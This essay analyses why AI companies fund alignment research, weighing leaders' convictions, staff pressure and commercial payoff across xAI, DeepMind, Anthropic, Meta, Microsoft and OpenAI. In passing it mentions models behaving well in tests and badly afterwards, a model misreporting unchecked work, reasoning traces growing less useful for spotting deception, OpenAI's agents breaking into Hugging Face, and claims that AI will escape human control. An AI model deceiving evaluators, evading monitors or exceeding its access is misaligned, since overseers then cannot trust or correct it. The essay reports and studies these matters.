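Musk replied on X that "everyone's job is safety" and that xAI did not want a "fake department" with no power, set up to reassure outsiders. He gave Tesla and SpaceX as examples of companies with safe products and no safety team, though both employ safety specialists. His point that a safety department can lack power is reasonable. OpenAI's Superalignment team had two eminent leaders and a public pledge of chips, and still could not get them. But spreading responsibility across a company works only if somebody has time for the problem, and engineers with a product deadline are unlikely to study models that do not exist yet.

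The former employees were also describing product safety. A company could neglect its image generator and still pay a few researchers to think about superintelligence, so their remarks do not prove that xAI had no speculative alignment research. Norman Mu, who led a safety team there, left the same month. In his farewell post he listed the team's achievements as the company's first risk framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training. All of these concerned models that xAI was releasing or about to release. He did not mention any work on more distant problems.

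### Who was responsible at xAI

Jimmy Ba, the xAI co-founder who led research and safety, announced on 10 February 2026 that he was leaving. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that six of the twelve founders had left, five of them within a year. At a staff meeting the day after Ba's announcement, Musk divided the company into four areas: the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, video, and Macrohard, a project to run a software company with AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). By May every co-founder except Musk had left, and an organisation chart from The Information showed Michael Nicolls, a senior vice-president of SpaceX, in charge of xAI.

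In a lawsuit in June, a former xAI engineer gave a different account of who had neglected safety. Devin Kim, who joined in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position, says xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to its leaders on AI safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his claim that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba, his supervisor, flouted those instructions. xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Kim is seeking damages, and his claims were untested in court when he sued. He had just become president of the Center for AI Safety, whose director xAI had once named as its adviser.

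If Kim is right, xAI had a leader who wanted safety work and a deputy who did not do it. That would fit Bertrand and Schoar's finding that executives below the chief executive account for much of the variation in research spending. Ba's departure should then have removed the obstacle, but the structure Musk announced a day later contained no safety group. This is easier to explain if the former employees who blamed Musk himself are right. Both accounts could be true if Musk gave general instructions in favour of safety but then rewarded people for speed.

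### A different theory of safety

Musk may lack the conviction he professes, or he may hold it and disagree with most alignment researchers about the remedy. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he does not expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. He thinks their best hope is to give AI good values, above all curiosity and respect for truth. A curious AI, he argues, would keep humanity around because people are more interesting than rocks. The main danger he sees is an AI trained to say things it does not believe, which he thinks could drive it insane.

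Patel pressed Musk on both parts of the theory. He objected that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union sought the truth about physics, which did not make them safe people to give power to. He added that a model could be right about physics and still lie to its users. If nobody could check its design for a rocket engine, it might be rewarded for doing the work properly when it had not. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", since a bad engine fails. SpaceX develops rockets by testing them this way, which works for faults that show up in a test and leave engineers free to try again. Testing is much less useful for a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards.

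Even so, the theory gives Musk a reason to fund some alignment research, because someone who relies entirely on an AI's values needs to know whether training has produced them. Musk told Patel that xAI was working on "debuggers" to trace a mistake or an attempted deception to its source inside the model, and he praised Anthropic's work of this kind. When Patel asked what he was waiting for before expanding the effort a hundredfold, Musk began to say that xAI had several hundred people, then turned to why he preferred to call them engineers. He didn't say how many worked on the debuggers.

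Musk has since stated his pessimism more bluntly. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) describes his first meeting with the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. Musk reportedly told them that AI would inevitably escape human control, so SpaceX had to build it first. Landymore finds this senseless, because if nobody can control the technology, it should not matter who builds it first. Musk's reasoning makes more sense if the first builder can at least choose the AI's initial values.

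In the funding model, a sincere pessimist could refuse to pay for research on control. Suppose a leader is almost sure that very capable models are coming (q = 0.95) but gives the research only one chance in a thousand of working (p = 0.001). Success would be worth $5 billion to the company and $1 trillion to everyone else. The company's expected gain from the research is $4.75 million, or about $65 million with the usual $60 million in side returns, which is less than the $200 million cost. To fund it anyway, the leader would have to value a dollar of benefit to others at 14 cents, about forty times the weight that was enough for the slightly altruistic leaders. A leader who fears AI therefore has reason to fund the research only if they also have some hope that it will succeed.

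Musk also had less commercial reason to fund alignment research. In the February interview, Patel put annual revenue at $20 billion for OpenAI, $10 billion for Anthropic and reportedly $1 billion for xAI. A company that is trying to catch up has a smaller business to protect and can wait for the leaders to publish their safety methods. One of the former employees complained that xAI did little except copy its rivals. But xAI seems to have underspent even on safety work that was in its commercial interest, since a management interested only in profit would have wanted to avoid the lawsuit that New Mexico filed on 1 December 2026. The state sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of real children there and that the companies had ignored years of warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

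More recently the company has put some effort into preventing misuse. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports that in mid-September 2026 Musk called the danger of AI "very significant at this point". A week later SpaceX released Grok 4.7, which it said had set records on two tests of how well models block malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). Such safeguards are useful for stopping people from misusing a model, but they do little to control a model with aims of its own.

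xAI is good evidence that stated conviction is not enough, even with control of the company. It is weaker evidence about conviction in the fuller sense, because Musk may not believe that the usual research would work, and his public warnings cost him nothing.

### DeepMind inside Google

Google DeepMind has had alignment researchers for about a decade, longer than any of the other companies. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, said the following year that AI was his greatest worry for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders got it to promise a board to oversee ethics and safety, but Google never disclosed who sat on it.

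The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks. The founders held strong views, but they failed to get the protection they wanted against a future conflict between Google's interests and their own.

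DeepMind had a technical safety team by 2016, when it sold almost nothing to the public. In 2017 the team published small puzzle worlds for testing whether a simple AI agent would cause needless damage, cheat its scoring system or avoid being switched off. It also worked with OpenAI on early human feedback experiments. Jan Leike, who contributed to both projects, left for OpenAI in 2021, and others at DeepMind continued the work.

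In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge. The combined laboratory had to build Gemini, Google's answer to ChatGPT, in a hurry, which was a severe test for a research group with no product. Early the next year Google DeepMind brought its safety teams into one organisation under Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, with responsibility for both Gemini and more capable future systems. Its AGI safety researchers reported that their group had grown by more than a third in 2023 and by about as much again in the first part of 2024.

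The research has moved somewhat closer to practical use since then. In March 2025 the laboratory's interpretability researchers reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, a popular method for splitting a model's internal activity into features that people can understand. Simpler methods had done better on a practical task, so the team put less effort into the technique. The researchers had scientific grounds for this decision, though commercial pressure could have led to the same one.

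Hassabis and Legg have been at DeepMind throughout, so its history does not show that a programme can last without convinced leaders, but it does show that one can last when those leaders have a boss who could overrule them. One likely reason is that the work costs Google so little. Alphabet spent about $49 billion on research and development in 2024, and a $200 million alignment programme would have been 0.4% of that. Google's executives would save little by closing it, and they might lose Hassabis or dozens of researchers whom they need for Gemini. In the funding model, keeping such people counts as a side return. Google's managers could therefore pay for the research even if the danger did not concern them, as long as it concerned the people they most want to keep.

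### Anthropic

Anthropic is consistent with both explanations, because it has a large programme, convinced founders who control the company, and a strong commercial reason to keep the programme. Its revenue grew several times over in 2026, and its leaders' warnings became more urgent over the same months. If its alignment spending also rose, nobody outside the company could tell how much of the increase came from its leaders' concern and how much from its revenue.

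The company's first two years are more useful evidence because it had researchers and almost no customers. It was already studying how models work internally and how to supervise them, but it did not have ordinary shareholders. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and longtime donor to efforts to reduce existential risk, led its first funding round of $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent donor to similar causes, led the $580 million round that followed. The early programme therefore shows what founders who are convinced of the risk do with money from investors who share that conviction. It is weak evidence of what they would do against the wishes of investors who wanted a profit.

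To separate the effect of leaders' convictions from that of expected payoff, we would need to see revenue collapse while the founders stayed, or the founders leave while revenue kept growing, and neither has happened.

### Safe Superintelligence, Meta and Microsoft

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he formally left OpenAI. They said the company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. This should be the clearest case of research driven by conviction, since the company has no customers whose needs could explain the work, but investors provided $1 billion within months and another $2 billion in 2025.

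Safe Superintelligence has published almost no research, so outsiders can see very little of what its investors paid for. Its founders planned to make AI more capable as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so an unknown part of its budget goes to the same kind of work that other companies do. Its investors also hope to become much richer if it succeeds. Gross left for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever said in an interview that November that he had begun to see more merit in releasing powerful AI gradually. If the company started selling products, it would face some of the pressures its founders had tried to avoid.

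Meta comes closest to the opposite case. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its votes and had never made AI danger a cause. Yann LeCun, for years its chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI might threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Under them Meta did a good deal of product safety work, such as building a model that screens harmful requests and answers. A few scattered papers went further, but they didn't amount to a research programme. In a 2024 paper, Meta's researchers had a language model grade its own answers and learn from the grades, reasoning that human judgement would eventually hold back models more capable than people. That problem limits performance as well as safety, so researchers can find it interesting without fearing AI.

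In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg wrote the next month that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns". LeCun soon left Meta. By early 2026 the new group had a director of alignment, Summer Yue. Meta's safety framework of February 2025 had covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026 its tests of Muse Spark, the group's first model, also covered loss of control.

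Zuckerberg was in charge before and after, and he is unlikely to have suddenly started caring more about other people. More likely, he changed his mind about what AI would become, or Meta needed to match its competitors once it had joined the race for superintelligence, or both. Either change would have raised the expected payoff of alignment research. It is too early to tell whether Meta's alignment work will go beyond testing its own releases.

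For years Microsoft sold OpenAI's models and had little need for speculative alignment research of its own. Its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI independently. Its responsible AI office dealt mostly with the company's products, and Microsoft closed a separate ethics team in 2023.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who was running the start-up Inflection AI. The year before, he had published a book about the difficulty of containing powerful technologies. In November 2025 he announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft and promised to keep its systems under human control. This was twenty months after he arrived, but only weeks after a new agreement with OpenAI lifted the restriction on Microsoft building such systems itself. The timing suggests that a convinced executive was not enough, and that Microsoft's interest in controlling superintelligence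 depended on whether it expected to build one.

### The cases side by side

| Company | Leaders' stated conviction | Leaders' control | Commercial reason for alignment research | Speculative alignment programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong since its founding | Strong | Weak at first, now strong | Lasting, but never tested by the founders' departure |
| Google DeepMind | Strong among the founders, milder at Google | Limited by Google | Moderate, now strong | Lasting, through a takeover and a merger |
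| OpenAI | Strong but divided | Strong since late 2023 | Strong | Lasting, though its main team did not survive |
| Safe Superintelligence | Very strong | Strong | Weak until it has a product | Unknown, because it publishes almost nothing |
| xAI | Strong in public | Very strong | Moderate, with much less revenue to protect | Little sign of one |
| Meta | Weak until 2025, moderate since | Very strong | Growing | Scattered papers, then a new effort |
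| Microsoft | Mixed, stronger since 2024 | Ordinary management | Weak until late 2025, growing since | New |

All three lasting programmes belong to companies whose leaders have expressed strong conviction. This is weak evidence of a link, because five of the seven companies have such leaders. If three of the seven companies were picked at random, all three would have such leaders 29% of the time.

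The ratings are also matters of judgement, and changing one can change the result considerably. If Musk is rated as unconvinced, four convinced companies remain, and the probability of the pattern arising by chance drops to 11%. If he is rated as convinced but OpenAI's programme is judged to have ended with Superalignment, there are two lasting programmes instead of three, and the probability is 48%. Doubting Musk's sincerity because xAI has no programme would be circular, since conviction would then go with programmes by definition.

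Commercial position matches the outcome better. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have the strongest models and a great deal to lose from an accident, and they are the only three companies with lasting programmes. That match would occur by chance only 3% of the time. But this figure overstates the support for the payoff explanation, because it is easy to find a description that fits three companies after seeing which three have lasting programmes.

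The timing also counts against a purely commercial explanation. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic began alignment research before they had much to sell, while Meta and Microsoft turned to it only when they set out to build superintelligence themselves. So conviction may explain why some companies started early, while commercial need explains why others followed and perhaps why the early programmes have lasted.

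The seven cases are also not independent, because much of the conviction in the table comes from a few dozen people who know one another. Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he was worried about DeepMind. Anthropic's founders and Sutskever came from OpenAI, and Suleyman helped found DeepMind before moving to Inflection and then Microsoft. Leike worked on alignment at DeepMind, led it at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2024.

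Those people also chose where to work. Someone who fears dangerous AI will tend to join or start a company that studies the problem, and to leave one that does not. People with that conviction would then be concentrated at companies with a programme, even if those companies funded it entirely for commercial reasons. If Hassabis and Legg left Google, that would be a better test than anything in the table, because their successors would inherit an established group and a parent company that can easily afford it, but need not share the founders' fears.

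## What staff convictions do to funding

Leaders who have no convictions about AI may still need to employ people who do. Few researchers know how to train a frontier model, and some of them want alignment research done, whether or not they do it themselves. Leaders who care only about profit may therefore fund this research to hire and keep those researchers. This is an ordinary business reason, but it would disappear if the researchers stopped caring about alignment.

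In the worked example, leaders with ordinary views and no altruism rejected a $200 million programme because they counted only $110 million in benefits: $50 million from the research itself and $60 million in side returns. Suppose the company has 1,000 researchers who would each want $150,000 more, over the life of the programme, to work somewhere without such a programme. Keeping it then saves $150 million in pay. The benefits now cover the cost, so the same leaders approve the programme without believing any of their staff's forecasts.

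Staff are harder to impress with a token programme than regulators are, because they can see which teams get the chips. A company that announces a programme and then gives it too few resources may lose the staff it hoped to keep, as OpenAI lost Jan Leike.

### What scientists give up to do science

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) tested whether scientists accept lower pay from employers that let them pursue and publish their own research. He studied biologists finishing their postdoctoral training, many of whom had several job offers at once, and compared the offers each person received. Comparing salaries across different scientists would have been misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom.

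Suppose a strong candidate can earn $90,000 at a company that allows publication or $110,000 at one that doesn't. A weaker candidate's only offer is $70,000 from a company that doesn't allow it. The strong candidate must give up $20,000 for the freedom to publish, but comparing average offers doesn't reveal this because the average is $90,000 for both kinds of job.

Stern found that employers who allowed more science offered the same person lower pay. The discount was about 25% in a 1999 draft of the study. The result held when he left out university jobs, but it depended critically on comparing offers to the same person.

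Scientists may not know early in their careers how much money they are giving up. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture slides, cites the economist Paula Stephan's argument that they choose largely without this information, out of love for their subject. Stern's biologists, by contrast, knew the salaries when they chose.

The 25% average for biologists may not apply to AI researchers, who earn far more. Many people who would give up $20,000 of an $80,000 salary would not give up $1 million of a $4 million package, though someone who is already rich may hardly notice another million. Other researchers have found that scientists differ widely in how much extra pay they would want for giving up publication, so an average for biologists is weak evidence about a few hundred alignment specialists.

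AI companies pay their staff largely in shares. A researcher who took a lower salary at Anthropic in 2023 because of its mission has probably ended up richer than one who took a higher salary elsewhere. The choice may have felt like a sacrifice at the time, but the gains since then make it hard to measure how large a sacrifice it was.

### Who moves where

In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. About eight engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic for every one who left Anthropic for OpenAI. These figures roughly fit the idea that researchers preferred companies that took the dangers of AI seriously, but they don't establish it, because OpenAI had more engineers to lose, Anthropic's shares were rising quickly, and the figures covered all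 kinds of staff, not just researchers.

That summer Meta tested researchers' loyalty more directly by making a few of them offers reportedly worth $100 million or more. Dario Amodei said that many at Anthropic had turned Meta down and that he would not raise individual salaries to match. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a mass departure would have been hard to hide.

Other moves had no clear connection to safety. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in January that three founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, were returning to OpenAI. John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment, but moved to Thinking Machines about six months later.

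Committed safety researchers have also joined OpenAI. Tomek Korbak came from Anthropic. Jasmine Wang returned in 2025 after leading a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for misalignment. OpenAI hired them to work on safety, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, feels at odds with much of traditional AI safety, according to a New Yorker article cited by Tech Brew. Altman added only that the company would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

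These hires are the best evidence that a lukewarm leader will pay for convinced staff. They are not conclusive, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worries about the same problems and may have wanted the researchers himself.

### November 2023

OpenAI's staff showed their power when the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned within days.

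The signatories cited the mission as a reason, writing that the directors lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They also accused the directors of saying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. The board had given almost no explanation for the dismissal, so an employee who cared about safety could sincerely believe that the directors were the greater danger to safety.

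The staff also had a lot of money at stake. Sherwood News notes that their equity could be worth millions of dollars, and OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone, so the staff risked little by threatening to leave. Loyalty to Altman and to one another was another reason to make the threat.

Staff had reasons of loyalty, money and mission to support Altman, so we can't tell from the letter which mattered most. Money alone could explain most of the signatures. It explains Sutskever's less well, because he must have known when he voted to remove Altman that doing so might lower the value of his shares. He said publicly that he regretted his part and had never intended to harm OpenAI.

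The revolt did not help alignment research. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that the new directors were more business-minded than the old ones and that, by most accounts, Superalignment's chip shortage grew worse. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, reports that the team got only 1% or 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, instead of the promised 20%.

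Alignment researchers could not have staged the revolt alone, because OpenAI's AGI safety staff were only about 4% of the company. The rest of the staff would have had to care enough about alignment to risk their jobs for it. The demand to reinstate Altman was also unusually easy to enforce, since everyone would know within days whether the board had met it, whereas most employees never hear about it when executives refuse a team's request for extra chips.

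### Resignations and a petition in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since its creation in early 2025, resigned in February 2026. His work there included studying why models flatter their users and developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism (Landymore, *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*). In his resignation letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The American Bazaar took this to mean that Anthropic's practice fell short of its public statements. But he also wrote about a series of interconnected crises, so the letter is weak evidence of any particular failing. Much of his work concerned the misuse of present models, and there is no sign that Anthropic changed its alignment budget after he left.

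Far more people backed the petition that followed in July, just after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies called for the industry to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety could catch up. Some executives of the top AI companies have since joined the calls for ways to avert a disaster, including a slowdown, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). That makes it hard to treat the petition purely as pressure from staff on their leaders. The signatories asked for government action. They did not threaten to resign or ask their employers for a larger research budget, and no company is known to have changed its research budget in response.

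Even so, the petition gives a rough idea of how many employees care. Korbak, Wang and Balesni count 394 signatories from OpenAI in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. If each would want $150,000 more to work at a company with no alignment programme, keeping the programme would save about $59 million, close to the $60 million in side returns that was too little in the worked example. To justify the $200 million programme to an indifferent leader, each signatory would have to want about $381,000 more. Some researchers might, but signing a petition is much easier than turning down that much pay.

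Jacob Coxon surrendered his equity in order to leave Anthropic on 8 September, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. State of AI reports that he had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His post had more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026), compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024.

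Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. He worked on making models more capable, so alignment research lost no staff when he left.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. According to Fortune (2026), he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he thought the risk from current models was low. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Few companies would welcome such remarks from a manager weeks before going public, and Anthropic had issued no response by the next day. Hubinger could speak this freely either because the founders agreed with him or because he would have been very hard to replace. His remarks support spending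 more on alignment, but there is no evidence that Anthropic did so because of them.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Coxon's post may have influenced him, but the Hugging Face attack, the petition and Anthropic's pledge were at least as likely to have prompted the promise. It concerned who could inspect the company's safety work and did not specify an amount for research funding.

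In October David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic. He had led the drafting of the company's current rules for handling catastrophic risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (*OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, 2026). OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures would grow with the models' abilities.

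This method is close to the "tight feedback loop" that Altman and Greg Brockman had defended when Leike resigned, so Robinson was disputing the company's whole theory of safety more than the size of any budget. He called his colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures, but it is not known to have changed its research programme afterwards.

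Some readers online wanted people who resign for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. Disclosure would help others judge how much those people had sacrificed, but it would not settle whether their criticism was correct. A person who no longer needs the salary may also be freer to tell the truth.

### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni around the time Robinson left. It said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

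Two of the three had worked closely with outsiders. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details and never in writing, that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. Balesni was helping several companies agree to keep their models' reasoning open to inspection. He said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she had been allowed to use for recruiting. The three wrote that she had asked IT to remove her access and that, after accidentally opening a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

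OpenAI told NPR that each of them had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It did not say what information they had mishandled. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, accepted that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but argued that the kind of information mattered a great deal. Without knowing what the information was, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was enforcing ordinary security rules or punishing them. OpenAI could also have done some of both, by applying a real rule more strictly to people whose outside contacts had become inconvenient.

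In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation and said the company had also objected to him discussing policy with outsiders. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter supporting Altman.

If OpenAI funded alignment research only to please its staff, publicly dismissing three well-known specialists worked against that aim. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes their warning that colleagues were now "afraid to speak". Either OpenAI considered the breaches serious enough to justify upsetting staff, or it thought few people would leave over the dismissals. In the second case, staff have less power than their scarcity suggests.

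The dismissals also interrupted some research close to speculative alignment. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it for signs of deception. Korbak had been working on why this reasoning had become less useful for monitoring OpenAI's latest Astra models. Even with the same budget, the project could progress more slowly because the person who knew it best had gone.

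The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, which included keeping the promise to outside evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

The collaboration therefore survived, but in a weaker form than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and thought the investigations valuable. He noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and instead presented the pilot as fulfilling a commitment made under an agreement with the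 White House. This is the only programme known to have changed after these events, and it pays for outside checks on OpenAI's work, which are separate from the company's own alignment research.

### When convinced researchers leave

Anthropic's employees can vote on some changes to the company's rules, but at most AI companies, staff's main power is to leave. Leaving can defeat its purpose, as the economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970, because when the people who care most about an organisation's quality go first, they are no longer there to make complaints that might have improved it.

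Suppose two companies each employ 1,000 researchers who would want $150,000 more to work without an alignment programme. Each company runs a $200 million programme that just breaks even, saving $150 million in pay and bringing in $50 million in other benefits. Then 200 researchers at the first company lose trust in its programme and move to the second. The first company's programme now saves only $120 million in pay and returns $170 million in total, so the company closes it. The second company's programme now returns $230 million, but the company may see no need to spend more on it. Total spending on alignment could fall by half without anyone changing their mind about AI.

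Researchers who change companies could create a new programme by joining a company that almost has enough reason to start one. But they tend to choose companies that already have a strong reputation, as Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. Anthropic gained an experienced leader for work it was already doing, and OpenAI lost one of the few people senior enough to argue with its executives about chips.

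One departure can also lead to another, because each gives those who remain less reason to think they can change anything from inside. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that his worries about OpenAI's culture began before the board crisis, and that the loss of three directors who cared about AGI safety largely settled the matter for him.

But OpenAI later hired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, so a company can replace convinced researchers as long as others still believe they can do useful work there. The October dismissals may make such hiring harder. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he believed he could do useful work there. When he stopped believing that, he left the AI industry, so no rival gained an advocate for safety.
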